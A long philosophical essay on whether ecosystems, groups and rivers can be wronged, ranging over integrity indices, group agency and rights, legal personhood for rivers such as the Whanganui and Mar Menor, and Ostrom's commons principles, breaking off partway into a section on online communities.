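The philosopher Yasha Rohwer and the writer Emma Marris went further in *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable* (2021). They argued that ecosystems change too much across space and time to be the kind of thing that has integrity, and that even relationships between species that evolved together are fleeting on a geological timescale. Pollen records support this argument by showing that tree species spread separately after the ice age. Rohwer and Marris think ecosystems look whole to us because human lives are short and our records do not go back far. They also think people who talk about integrity usually care about diversity, complexity or a landscape they love, and should name those things instead.

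Karr, Eric Larson and Ellen Chu replied in *Ecological integrity is both real and valuable* (2022) that four decades of work on integrity had produced effective ways to detect human damage in coral reefs and tropical forests as well as streams. They also noted that integrity is already a goal in law. Their best example is the Scioto River in Ohio, which recovered so well between 1979 and 2017 that as many as 70 fish species could live in the main river near Columbus, including some that had been absent for more than a century.

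Marris and Rohwer (2022), in *The concept of ecological integrity may have been useful*, answered that usefulness does not make the concept real or morally valuable. As a matter of logic, they are right. Sailors navigated for centuries by imagining the stars fixed to a sphere around the Earth, though no such sphere exists. One can also describe the Scioto's recovery without mentioning integrity, by saying that the water is cleaner and the fish are back.

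But "diversity" is not an adequate replacement. Karr and colleagues warned in 1986 that in western American streams with few native species, a rise in the number of species often means that introduced or pollution-tolerant fish have arrived. A simple count would record this as an improvement. Karr's index is designed to detect the problem by also considering which species are present. Rohwer and Marris could reply that treating the newcomers as damage is the sort of value judgment they want people to state openly.

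The argument from change over geological time is weaker. Even if a forest will have broken up in 10,000 years, it can still lose half its species in ten. The argument does rule out a permanent reference state. Jens-Christian Svenning, an ecologist at Aarhus University, has proposed a definition of integrity that doesn't require one. Under his definition, an ecosystem's composition can change, and introduced species that improve how it works are even welcome, provided that the world doesn't lose evolutionary lineages as a result. This answers much of Rohwer and Marris's objection, but it also comes close to their suggestion that the real concern is diversity.

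### The streams of the Chesapeake Bay

Governments still use such indices. The Chesapeake Bay Program, a partnership between the US federal government and states on the east coast, scores streams by the insects and other invertebrates that live on their beds. *Stream Health in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed, 2018* (Buchanan, Jepsen and Young 2025) reports that 66.7 per cent of stream miles were healthy in 2018–2023, compared with 56.4 per cent in 2000–2005.

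In 2014 the partners promised to improve 10 per cent of stream miles above a 2008 baseline, which a workshop later defined as the average for 2006–2011. The gain since then is 6.0 percentage points, so they have missed the goal, though they would have met it with a 2000–2005 baseline, from which the gain is 10.3 points. The agreement's 2025 revision replaces the fixed baseline with a goal of adding at least 4,340 healthy miles every six years. This avoids arguments about the starting year, but if 5,000 healthy miles were lost in one six-year period, regaining them in the next would count as success.

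"Healthy" here includes streams rated only fair. Counting only those rated good or excellent would lower the share from 66.7 to 50.6 per cent, but raise the gain since 2000–2005 to 14.1 points. The most recent gain, 1.4 points, is uncertain because floods and the pandemic disrupted monitoring in that period and teams sampled fewer than half of the small catchments. New data and a change of method have since lowered the estimates for earlier periods by 1 to 3 points.

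The long-term improvement is more convincing, because it has continued through four periods and the share of streams rated excellent rose from 16.4 to 28.2 per cent. But streams are getting worse in two heavily farmed regions in the east. Buchanan and colleagues expect a planned review of the index, including how it selects reference sites, to change the percentages but not the overall trend.

### From a low score to a wrong

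An index can show how far an ecosystem has moved from a chosen baseline, and often in which respects, but not whether anybody has wronged it. Suppose beavers dam a stream, and the slow, silty water drives out the darters. On the next stream, a developer builds a dam of the same size with the same effect. The two streams may get identical scores, yet hardly anyone would say that the beavers had done wrong. Judging the developer requires knowing why the developer built the dam, who agreed to it, and whether a stream can be wronged at all.

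Nelson argues that finding an ecosystem ill could itself be a reason to regard it with concern. This would follow if "ill" meant roughly what it means for an animal. *Do ecosystems have functions?* denies that ecosystems can function or malfunction, and recommends the term "processes" to keep hidden judgments out of descriptions. If that is right, a low score is a reason for concern only to someone who already cares about what the stream has lost.

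If integrity is a real property, different ways of measuring it should largely agree. Mendez Angarita, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Different Forms of Ecological Integrity*, compared nine global maps and found that 73 per cent of the world's land had high integrity on at least one map, but less than 1 per cent had it on all nine. This seems to count against integrity being a single property, but requiring all nine maps to agree is a demanding test, and some of the cut-offs for "high" were arbitrary. More than two thirds of the land with a largely intact mix of species also scored well for physical structure. However, all the maps rely to some extent on data about human pressure, such as roads and population, so they would partly agree even if integrity did not exist.

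A better test would use Karr and colleagues' claim that ecosystems with integrity withstand most natural disturbances or recover from them quickly. Biologists could score a few hundred streams on the index, wait for a severe drought, and see which streams recovered. If the index predicted recovery better than the number of species or the chemistry of the water did, it would be measuring something they don't. If it did no better, biologists would lose little by following Rohwer and Marris's advice to drop the word "integrity".

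The Chesapeake data offer weak evidence that integrity brings stability. At 123 sites sampled at least twelve times, scores varied least from year to year where the average was excellent, but they also varied little where it was very poor. This may be partly because a stream whose average is near the top or bottom of the scale has little room to vary.

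## Can a crowd or a people be wronged apart from its members?

Unlike a stream, a crowd is made up of individuals who can clearly be wronged. The open question is whether the group is also wronged, beyond what its members suffer. When a government suppresses a minority's language, it harms every child punished at school for speaking it. People often add that the government has wronged the minority as a people. That may be shorthand for the children and their families, or it may be a claim about something beyond these individuals.

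### When a group is an agent

The philosopher Peter French distinguished organizations, such as the Red Cross or an oil company, from collections, such as the people at a bus stop. As Peter Jones explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, French thought an organization could be a moral agent if it acted on purposes of its own, made rational decisions about them, and changed its conduct in response to events and ethical criticism. Its rules, offices and decision procedures make this possible. It also stays the same organization when its members change.

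Christian List and Philip Pettit start from agents in general, so that their test is not tailored to companies. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, gives three conditions:

- *Representation.* The entity has states that encode beliefs about how things are.
- *Motivation.* It has states that encode goals.
- *Action.* It responds to information from its surroundings and pursues its goals in line with its beliefs.

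List and Pettit also require a minimum of rationality, above all that the entity's attitudes stay consistent with one another over time. Even a thermostat qualifies as an agent, since it registers one temperature, aims at another and switches the heating on. A *moral* agent must also be able to judge its choices right or wrong and act on those judgments.

Anthony Quinton thought all talk of group attitudes was metaphor. In his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that most workers are. List replies that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is some reason to think they are agents. That reply depends on how strongly one reads "cannot", because someone with enough patience might always be able to explain the same actions in terms of managers and voters. The way groups vote provides a better answer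 to Quinton.

### Three judges and two premises

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a court of three judges. The law makes a defendant liable if the defendant's negligence caused the injury and the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, and not otherwise. The judges think as follows:

| | Caused the injury? | Owed a duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
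| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority's answer to every question, it holds that the defendant meets both conditions for liability and yet is not liable. This happens because A and C accept one premise, B and C accept the other, and only C accepts both. Such conflicts need not be rare. If each judge were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the premises, a conflict would occur in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent.

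Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. A group can adopt the majority view on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. The court could vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from them, which would make the defendant liable. It could also keep the majority's verdict and give up one of the premises. Either way, it needs a procedure that does more than count votes on each question separately.

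A group that never votes on premises still faces the problem over time. Pettit imagines a political party whose members vote in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending, and in September for more spending on everything else. The party has then promised all three, even if no member holds all three views. A party that did this regularly could not pursue any programme, and voters would laugh at it. Pettit concludes that any group with a lasting purpose is under heavy pressure to let past decisions constrain new ones.

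Combining numerical estimates can produce the same kind of inconsistency as combining yes-or-no judgments. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's first two figures multiply to give the third. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which imply a total of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of the total is 2,900 billion. Using averages instead of medians can produce the same mismatch.

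In Pettit's most extreme example, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy equipment that guards against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the equipment would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each point, so if they vote on each point separately, the company will decide to buy. Quinton's account doesn't allow for this, since the company has reached a view that none of its members holds.

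Critics of group agency answer that members know how the procedure works and can manipulate it. Judge A, who thinks the defendant should not be held liable, could pretend to doubt that the negligence caused the injury. The court would then reject that premise by two to one and find for the defendant. Its official view on causation would reflect A's tactics, which an observer who treated the court as a single mind would miss. This is a good reason to keep looking at the members, but it doesn't show that the court has no view, because the court will still act on the finding and treat it as a precedent.

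### A company, a mob, a queue and a public

The entries below apply List and Pettit's conditions to four typical groups.

| Group | Represents the world? | Has aims of its own? | Acts on them as a group? | Stays consistent over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes, in accounts and reports | Yes, its board sets them | Yes, through its staff | Usually, because its rules tie later decisions to earlier ones |
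| Mob | Briefly, if most members believe the same rumour | Briefly, if they share a target | Loosely | No |
| Bakery queue | No | No, each person wants bread | No | Has no views to keep consistent |
| Dispersed public, such as a country's taxpayers | No, polls only add up private opinions | No | No | No |

The queue passes one of French's tests because it survives a change of members. People leave at the front and join at the back, so by noon it may contain nobody who was there at nine, yet most people would call it the same queue. Passing this test is not enough to make a group an agent. The queue is not one because it has no aim beyond the separate aims of the people in it.

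The majority views of a dispersed public can be inconsistent, as the court's can. For example, pollsters may find majorities for lower taxes, higher spending and less borrowing. Unlike the court, the public has no procedure for deciding which of these to give up. It can elect a government, but then the government or the state is the agent.

Mobs are the hardest case to classify. French's critics argue that organization is a matter of degree and that some lynch mobs show signs of the moral agency he reserved for companies. A lynch mob has a target and may have leaders. But if half of its members want to burn down the courthouse and the other half want to go home, nothing determines what the mob as a whole intends, and it splits.

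Research has found more order in crowds than their reputation suggests. In 1895 Gustave Le Bon described people in crowds as losing their reason and individuality. In 1984 the psychologist Stephen Reicher published a study of a riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol, where the crowd had attacked the police and selected targets such as a bank. Rioters mostly left homes and local shops alone and did not chase the police beyond the neighbourhood. Reicher argued that a shared identity as people of St Pauls set these limits. John Drury and colleagues later collected accounts from survivors of the London bombings of July 2005, who described strangers helping one another in the dark much more often than selfishness or panic. These accounts may overstate the help, since people who died without it could not give theirs, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with Le Bon's description.

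These crowds had shared norms, which each person could follow without consulting the others, but no way of making decisions as a group. If the police in St Pauls had offered to withdraw in return for calm, nobody could have accepted on the crowd's behalf.

### Strangers who fail to organize

Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be morally responsible for failing to act. She imagined strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger beat another without stopping it, though together they easily could. She thought we can blame the collection for not acting as a group if the right response is obvious. Otherwise, we can still blame the strangers for not forming a group that could decide what to do.

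Held thought this blame falls on every member of a random collection, perhaps in different proportions. An organization is different because its fault does not automatically pass to each employee.

Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, tests this on a harder version, in which the attacker is too strong for any one passenger but not for two. No passenger had a duty to tackle the attacker alone, so it is unclear what each is guilty of. Each could be guilty of not trying to organize the others, but that is an individual failing and not the group's failure to stop the attack. Schmid then supposes that one passenger calls the police, appeals to everyone in the carriage and gets no response. This passenger has done nothing wrong but still belongs to the collection that failed to act, because the others should have acted with him or her and not separately.

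Schmid responds that the passengers can be jointly aware of the attack as something that *they*, together, ought to stop. If they don't stop it, they fail collectively, and responsibility for the failure passes to those who refused. This fits how people talk about such cases, but it blames the same passengers one would blame anyway for refusing to help, so it is hard to see what the collective failure adds.

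Held was at least right to expect some action from strangers. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, and reported in 2020 that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten.

### Agency is not moral standing

Held's argument concerns blame, but a group that can't be blamed might still be wronged. People can wrong a newborn baby, for example, even though it isn't capable of doing wrong. So unless rights require agency, a crowd's lack of agency doesn't settle whether people can wrong it.

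Some philosophers, such as Adina Preda, think that only groups with decision procedures can have rights as groups. Preda holds the *choice theory*, on which having a right means having control over what others must do, so only a being that can choose has rights. On the *interest theory*, someone has a right if an interest of theirs is important enough to put others under a duty. Babies can have rights on this theory, and so can groups that cannot act, provided that groups can have interests.

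List accepts that some groups are agents but denies that they have moral standing. He discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. List thinks that society should be able to hold such a company responsible, but that a company matters only for what it does for others, because only the people in it have subjective experiences. A company can have rights to own property and make contracts, but only because those rights serve people, and perhaps animals.

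This resembles Feinberg's reason for denying that a species has interests, and it depends on a claim about consciousness. List argues that experience seems to need the kind of dense, fast feedback found in the brain's cortex, which organizations lack. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Few people will accept that conclusion, but there is no agreed theory of consciousness that could refute it. For now, List's position is more plausible, and it implies that the best-organized groups do not necessarily have the best claim to moral concern.

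### "Their" right or "its" right

Jones distinguishes two ways to understand a group's right. On the *corporate* conception, the group holds the right as a single entity with its own moral standing. On the *collective* conception, the members hold the right jointly, and only they have moral standing. On both conceptions, no member holds the right alone.

The collective conception comes mainly from Joseph Raz. Suppose heavy traffic makes a city dangerous for pedestrians. One pedestrian's interest in safety is not enough to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the combined interest of 200,000 pedestrians may be. If so, the pedestrians together have a right that none of them has alone. They can have this right even if they have no leader or common culture and don't know one another.

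*Group rights and shared interests* notes that this view puts stamp collectors and nations on the same footing, as collections of individuals with a shared interest. This suits anyone wary of treating nations as persons. The view also lets a crowd or dispersed public have rights without having to qualify as an agent.

The corporate conception suits cases in which the group's interest comes first. A football club has an interest in winning, so it may be good for the club to drop a player who is out of form. The player shares that interest as a member, even while hating the decision. It would be odd to work out what is good for the club by adding up what is good for each player. The corporate conception also lets a group keep its right as its members change. On the collective conception, each birth or death strictly produces a new set of right-holders, though this matters little in practice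 if the newcomers have the same interest.

### The loss of a language

Suppose a state bans a minority language from its schools for sixty years, and the number of speakers falls from 50,000 to 50.

On the collective conception, the original speakers had a strong joint claim. Denise Réaume calls a language a *participatory good*, which a person can enjoy only if others enjoy it too. Clean air is different, because each person breathes it separately. Réaume argues that only a group can have a right to a participatory good, and that such rights hold against outsiders. The majority may have to stop interfering and perhaps pay for schools, but the right does not let the speakers force their own children to keep the language. James Morauta objects that an individual could in principle have such a right, for example a right that others converse with him in his language. The objection works better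 as a logical point than as a practical proposal, because such a right would give one person a strange power over everyone else.

The collective conception is awkward because it makes the strength of a claim depend on how many people share it. Fifty speakers of a language have a much weaker claim to publicly funded schools than 50,000 have, so the state has weakened the claim against it by suppressing the language. A defender can answer that the survivors and their families now have a different claim, to repair of a past wrong. That seems right, but this claim rests on how people lost the language rather than on their present interest in it.

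The corporate conception explains the history more easily. On this view, a single people had the language, the state took it away, and the same people still has a complaint after every child from those classrooms has died. Many nations think of themselves this way. Jones observes, however, that whether a group has an identity beyond its members depends partly on how we see it. Sceptics add that ethnic and cultural groups shift, overlap and contain smaller groups with their own claims, so granting rights to one may create the entity that was supposed to have held them all along.

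A second version of the case counts against the corporate conception. Suppose there was no ban, and parents chose to raise their children in the majority language because they preferred it. On the collective conception, nobody has wronged the speakers. But if the people is a separate entity with an interest in its language, it has suffered the same loss as before, and the parents caused it. Anyone who would let the people enforce that interest against the parents has to explain why it should prevail over the parents' own interests. Liberal critics of group rights are usually worried about a group's interest being enforced against its members in this way.

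### The dispersal of a lawful protest

Suppose 2,000 people march lawfully to a town hall, and the police break up the march without good reason. Human rights documents usually describe the right at stake as an individual right that people exercise together. Jones doubts that having a right can always be separated from exercising it in this way. In his example of an integrated act of worship, each person may have an individual right to take part, but the right to stage the act as a whole belongs to the worshippers as a group.

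The same reasoning applies to the march. If the police allowed marchers only to stand alone on separate street corners with placards, each could still express an opinion, but there would be no march. If the police instead turned back 1,950 people at the station, the 50 who reached the town hall would also lose their protest, even though the police had not stopped them.

The collective conception explains this well. The marchers shared an interest in demonstrating together, and the police defeated it. The corporate conception is less helpful, because a crowd that formed an hour ago and will be gone by evening is a poor candidate for an entity with its own standing. If a trade union organized the march, the union might have a corporate right that the police infringed. But many marchers may not belong to the union, and they would have the same complaint if nobody had organized the march.

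### Does any harm remain?

Those who think a group's loss is nothing more than its members' losses have to count those losses properly. A marcher loses the chance to take part in a large protest, which is different from being unable to speak. Someone who grows up without a grandparent's language loses an option, even if they never miss it. Michael Hartney defends the principle behind this view, that only individual human lives have ultimate value. Miodrag Jovanović holds instead that a people or a linguistic group can have value apart from what it contributes to its members' wellbeing.

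Pettit's workers are perhaps the best example of a group that could be wronged apart from its members. They voted on the three points, so their company decided to buy the safety equipment, although each of them opposed it. If the treasurer ignores the decision and pays out the rise instead, every worker gets the outcome he or she preferred. If the treasurer has nevertheless wronged somebody, the company seems the obvious victim, because the treasurer overrode its decision without going against any worker's preference.

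An individualist can reply that each worker also had an interest in the agreed procedure, and that the treasurer took away their share in running the company. This explains the wrong without a further victim. If all the workers found out and none minded, it would be hard to say who still had a complaint. A defender of the corporate conception could say that the company had then changed its mind, so the example is not decisive. But the example gives no reason to think the company's complaint could outlast those of its members.

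A harm to the group alone would require a case in which no member loses anything. The language that parents freely gave up comes close, if we suppose that their descendants are content and have lost no option they would have valued. Jovanović could still say that something of value has gone, and many people would agree. But, as with the painless extinction of the birds, one can regret the loss without finding a victim. The only people who could have wronged the group are the parents, who spoke to their children in the language they preferred.

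The question matters when a court awards compensation. If someone defrauds an English company, the company can sue, but its shareholders generally cannot also recover the resulting fall in the value of their shares, because that would pay for the same loss twice. If a court had already compensated every speaker of a suppressed language, and their descendants, a further award to the people as a whole would face a similar objection. The court would have to identify a loss that the earlier payments had not covered.

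## Who speaks for a river? Standing, guardians and results

Christopher Stone thought that courts missed a loss of this kind whenever they dealt with a polluted stream. They might compensate the people along its banks, but nobody had to repair the stream. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), Stone argued that a thing holds legal rights only if it meets three conditions:

1. Someone can bring a case in its name.
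2. The court takes injury to the thing itself into account.
3. The remedy goes to the thing's benefit.

To adapt one of Stone's examples, suppose a mill does $10,000 of damage a year to a stream, measured by the cost of cleaning the water and restocking the fish. The landowners downstream lose a total of $3,000 a year, and cleaner equipment would cost the mill $5,000 a year. If a court counts only the landowners' losses, the mill will pay them and keep polluting, but it will buy the equipment if the court counts the damage to the stream.

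The landowners may never sue, since some may depend on the mill for their living and others may have lost too little to justify a lawyer's fee. Even if they win an order against the mill, they can accept payment not to enforce it. Stone therefore wanted courts to appoint a guardian for the stream, as they do for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs. An environmental group could apply for the role.

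### The Mineral King case

When Stone wrote, the US Supreme Court was considering a dispute over Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. The Forest Service had approved a $35 million Disney ski resort there, designed for 14,000 visitors a day. The Sierra Club, a conservation group, sued to stop it but chose not to base its case on its members' use of the valley.

In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the club could not bring the case. The majority accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can count as an injury, but it required whoever sues to be among the injured. It reasoned that otherwise any group or citizen could use the courts to vindicate "their own value preferences".

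In his dissent, Justice William Douglas cited Stone and proposed letting people sue in the name of the valley. He pointed out that American courts already accepted ships and companies as parties. He thought people who hike, fish or camp in a place would be its legitimate spokesmen, but those who had only read about it in the news might not be.

People who know a place well can still disagree about it. Douglas's examples of people with a meaningful relation to a river include both a canoeist and a logger. Justice Harry Blackmun, who also dissented, expected the valley's residents to welcome the resort at first because it would bring them work.

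The majority left the club free to amend its complaint, and the club did so. Disney never built the resort, and in 1978 Congress added Mineral King, which had never been a party to a case, to Sequoia National Park.

### Choosing guardians and limiting them

Stone's idea reached the Whanganui through a 2010 article by the Māori legal scholar Jacinta Ruru and her student James Morris. Janata Weekly's *Rights for Rivers* recounts that they noticed the idea resembled the Māori understanding of rivers as living beings. Government officials and Māori leaders could not agree on who owned the river, so they took up the idea that it might own itself.

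New Zealand's 2017 Act creates a two-person office, Te Pou Tupua, to act in the river's name. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one person and a government minister nominates the other, but the two sides appoint both jointly, and both must act in the river's interests. The Act leaves bargaining over the river to a separate strategy group of up to 17 members, which has seats for farming, tourism and Genesis Energy, the company that runs the hydroelectric scheme on the headwaters.

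The guardians have less power than the phrase "legal person" suggests. Nobody needs their consent to take, dam or divert the river's water or to discharge waste into it, though officials may treat them as an affected party in permit applications. Using the riverbed may require their consent.

The Act also protects the river if its guardians make a mistake. In New Zealand, officials normally disregard a project's effects on anyone who has agreed to it in writing, but they must consider the effects on the river even if the guardians agree. The Whanganui's guardians therefore can't trade away the river's interests as easily as Stone's landowners could trade away their stream's.

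The Mar Menor has three guardian bodies. A committee of representatives has 13 members, six from the national and regional governments and seven from the public. A monitoring commission brings together municipalities and groups such as farmers, fishers and environmentalists, and a scientific committee advises. Royal Decree 90/2025 sets out how they work. Lozano Cutanda (2025), in *La personificación jurídica del Mar Menor*, objects that neither the law nor the decree explains how these bodies should work with the existing water, coastal and regional authorities, whose tasks often overlap with theirs.

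Anyone may sue in the lagoon's name, so a case can go ahead even if the guardians are too timid to bring one. But two groups could also ask a court for opposite things on the lagoon's behalf. Stone preferred a single guardian partly because a defeat in court would then bind the natural object, so a group that lost could not reorganize under a new name and sue again.

India's attempt failed over liability and jurisdiction. In March 2017 the Uttarakhand High Court declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons and named three officials as their guardians: the director of the national clean-up programme, the state's chief secretary and its advocate general. The state appealed, asking who would pay if a river flooded and the families of the dead sued. It also pointed out that the rivers flow through other states, where its officials have no authority. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling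 in July.

New Zealand's Parliament had already dealt with the first problem. Te Pou Tupua is responsible for the river's liabilities, but its two members are not personally liable if they act in good faith. The Crown keeps certain liabilities for the parts of the bed it used to own.

The Indian court's choice of guardians had another weakness. An advocate general is the state's lawyer, so if a public sewage works polluted the Ganges, the same person would have had to act for both sides. Similarly, Stone had opposed relying on government departments because they must serve many interests at once.

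### How could a guardian know what a river wants?

Stone thought this objection had little force. He could see from dry blades and yellow patches that his lawn needed water, and he thought this was clearer than any sign the Attorney General gets that "the United States" wants to appeal a judgment. But the lawn needs water only to remain a lawn. If nobody watered it, tougher plants would replace the grass, and it is hard to say the ground would be worse off. Stone conceded that such judgments become less certain as the entity gets larger. It is easier to say that a stand of pines needs cleaner air than to say what a mountain needs.

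The Mar Menor is a real example of the problem. In the early 1970s engineers widened one of the channels to the Mediterranean, which made the lagoon less salty and let new species in. A guardian could argue that it is in the lagoon's interests to narrow the channel and restore the older, saltier lagoon, or to keep the channel open so that seawater dilutes the pollution.

One response is to use health in place of wants. The Whanganui Act directs the guardians to promote the river's "health and well-being", which it defines to include social, cultural and economic well-being. Someone could therefore defend a hydroelectric dam as good for the river because it supports jobs. Even a purely ecological definition would need a baseline, as the indices of integrity do.

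The Act gives more definite guidance through four values drawn from Māori tradition. One describes the river as flowing from the mountains to the sea, which counts against sending its headwaters into another catchment. Another is the saying "I am the River and the River is me", which expresses the tribes' inseparable connection with the river and their responsibility for it. On this view, the guardians do not have to guess at a stranger's wishes. This answer is coherent for people who share the tradition. A farmer who doesn't share it can still accept the values as law, but would then be accepting Parliament's decision, not a fact about the river. Other rivers may have no such tradition, or several that conflict.

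Scientific advice helps with a narrower set of questions. The Mar Menor's scientists can estimate how much nitrate will set off an algal bloom, but many disputes are about how people should use the lagoon. El Latido's *Solicitan nuevamente la prohibición de las motos náuticas* (2026) reports a renewed request to the committee of representatives to support a total and permanent ban on jet skis. Biologists can measure how much the noise disturbs birds and fish, but whether that justifies a ban depends on how people weigh the animals' interests against the riders'.

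Critics are therefore largely right that guardians express human judgments, but guardians can still be useful. Stone noted that a polluted lake harms many people whose losses are too small or too remote for a lawsuit, such as owners of summer homes, sellers of fishing bait and people not yet born. A guardian could present all these losses to a court, and Stone also wanted guardians to include the deaths of eagles and inedible crabs.

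A more serious worry is that nobody is well placed to notice when a guardian does a bad job. Shareholders can dismiss directors who misjudge a company's interests, and a child whose guardian wasted the family money can complain as an adult. Stone saw this problem and suggested that the attorney general supervise guardians, as already happens with many charities. In New Zealand, the Auditor-General audits Te Pou Tupua, which must also report to the tribes.

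### Cases won

Ecuador has the longest record in court. In 2011 a provincial court ruled for the Vilcabamba River against a local government that had dumped rubble in it while widening a road. Two landowners sued in the river's name, but they also had a strong interest of their own because the rubble had worsened flooding on their property. They later complained that the government was slow to carry out the judgment.

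In a 2017 study, Craig Kauffman and Pamela Martin examined 13 such lawsuits in Ecuador and found that 10 had succeeded. This success rate is a poor guide to how well the law protects nature, because people choose which cases to bring and some of the successes were actions by the government, including one against illegal miners. A challenge to the large, government-supported Mirador copper mine failed.

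The Los Cedros judgment of 2021 is stronger evidence, because Ecuador's Constitutional Court stopped mining that the government had authorized. But the judges also relied on people's right to water and on the failure to consult local communities properly, and they might have stopped the mining on those grounds alone.

Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the Atrato River has rights and ordered the government to act against illegal gold mining, but the mining has continued. International Rivers' *Environmental and Social Organizations Welcome the Introduction of Colombia's River Rights Bill* (2026) describes a 20-article bill, introduced this year, that would turn the country's river rulings into a national legal framework. The campaigners' support for the bill suggests they do not think the rulings are enough.

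Supporters also count the places that have adopted such laws (for example, KEPW – Whole Community News, *CELDF releases 1st ‘State of Rights of Nature Report’*, 2026), but a river can gain rights without getting any cleaner.

### Money and regulation at the Mar Menor

In 2016 an algal bloom turned the Mar Menor into what local people called "green soup" and killed most of its underwater meadows by blocking the light. *Mar Menor* (Piñero, 2026) describes the recovery as incomplete. The national government has carried out only a quarter of its €675 million plan for the lagoon, and an independent evaluation of the spending has only just begun.

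The order of events makes it hard to credit personhood with any improvement so far. The region passed its own protection law in 2020, and the national government announced its plan in 2021. The lagoon became a legal person in September 2022, the first ecosystem in Europe with rights of its own (Grodira and Siyez, 2026, *El Mar Menor y sus derechos*). The decree that organized its guardians came only in February 2025, so they could not have caused any clearing of the water before then. The weather also matters, because heavy rain washes fertilizer off the fields and a dry year can make the lagoon look healthier than it is.

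Protection of the same lagoon still depends heavily on ordinary regulation. In September 2026 the regional parliament debated changes to the 2020 law. Calvo and Almagro's *El PP debate rebajar las sanciones del Mar Menor* (2026) reports that the changes would reduce penalties for polluters, though a spokesman for the conservative People's Party insisted that everything now forbidden would stay forbidden. In Murcia Plaza's *Laura Martín, comisionada del Mar Menor* (2026), the national official responsible for restoring the lagoon objects that the reform lowers limits and relaxes requirements. According to the Constitutional Court, other laws determine what counts as a violation of the lagoon's rights, so weakening those laws could weaken the rights too.

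The guardians also oppose the reform. El Latido's *La Tutoría del Mar Menor exige información a las administraciones* (2026) reports that the committee of representatives restated its opposition on 1 October and again demanded information from the authorities about water management. The committee probably has little power to make them answer, since it had to ask again.

The Whanganui settlement made the river a legal person and included a fund of NZ$30 million for its health. The guardians must distribute the government's contribution through a competitive process. If farmers use a grant to fence cattle out of a stream and the water improves, the improvement is due to the fence, which the government could have paid for without making the river a legal person.

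### A comparison that would show the difference

To estimate the effect of personhood, researchers would need to compare places that are similar in most other respects. Suppose a lagoon becomes a legal person and the nitrate entering it falls by 30 per cent over the next five years, while the nitrate entering similar lagoons with as much funding and equally strict farming rules falls by 25 per cent. The best estimate of the effect of personhood would then be 5 percentage points, provided that the lagoons had been on similar trends beforehand. That condition is hard to meet, because people tend to seek rights for a lagoon after a disaster, when some recovery is likely anyway.

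Matching the lagoons on funding could also hide part of the effect, and would hide most of it if guardians work mainly by persuading governments to spend more. Researchers should therefore compare the lagoons both with and without this matching, and treat the difference as a rough sign of how much of personhood's effect comes through funding.

In 2017 the Australian state of Victoria created an independent council to speak for the Yarra River without making the river a legal person. If rivers with such councils did as well as rivers with legal personality, being represented would seem to matter more than legal status. Victoria also has a public body that owns water rights and can release water into rivers that need it, which the Whanganui's guardians cannot do.

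Too few rivers have guardians for statistics to show much yet, so researchers will also have to trace particular decisions. They could look for permits that officials refused after a guardian objected, and check whether officials had granted similar permits before. The Mar Menor reform would be a harder case because, if the regional parliament dropped it, both the guardians and the national official who opposed it could claim some credit.

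The Spanish government could have made this work easier. Lozano Cutanda notes that its advisory body, the Council of State, recommended regular evaluations of the Mar Menor scheme and a complete rethink if it proved ineffective. The government left the evaluations out of the decree.

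## Online communities, their boundaries, and undisclosed AI participants

Unlike a lagoon, which depends on people to keep harm out, a group of people can set and enforce its own boundary. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that share a resource their members can use up, such as a pasture, a fishery or irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared arrangements that had lasted for generations and drew eight design principles from them. The first is that the group defines who may use the resource and where the resource ends.

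One of Ostrom's cases is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. On 1 February 1483 its residents founded an association to regulate their shared summer pasture, forests and waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture, and the residents decided whom to admit. A rule from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the pasture as he could feed over the winter.

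The villagers weed and manure the pasture, maintain its paths and rebuild the corrals after avalanches. If this work produces enough extra grass for 100 cows and 50 families share it, each family can keep two more cows. If 50 families from elsewhere could also bring their herds, each village family could keep only one more cow for the same work, and might well stop doing it. People also have little reason to leave grass for next year if strangers can take it first.

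Ostrom did not think a closed boundary was enough, since the villagers could still overgraze the pasture themselves. Törbel's cow rule is also easy to enforce, because somebody has to count each family's cows anyway to work out its share of the cheese, and the official who fines offenders keeps half the money.

### Testing the principle

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles and coded 77 separate cases. They split the first principle in two because a group can know exactly who its members are without agreeing where its forest ends. The entries below cover the cases with enough information.

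| Boundary | Successful cases where it was clear | Successful cases where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the resource | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Where the resource ends | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

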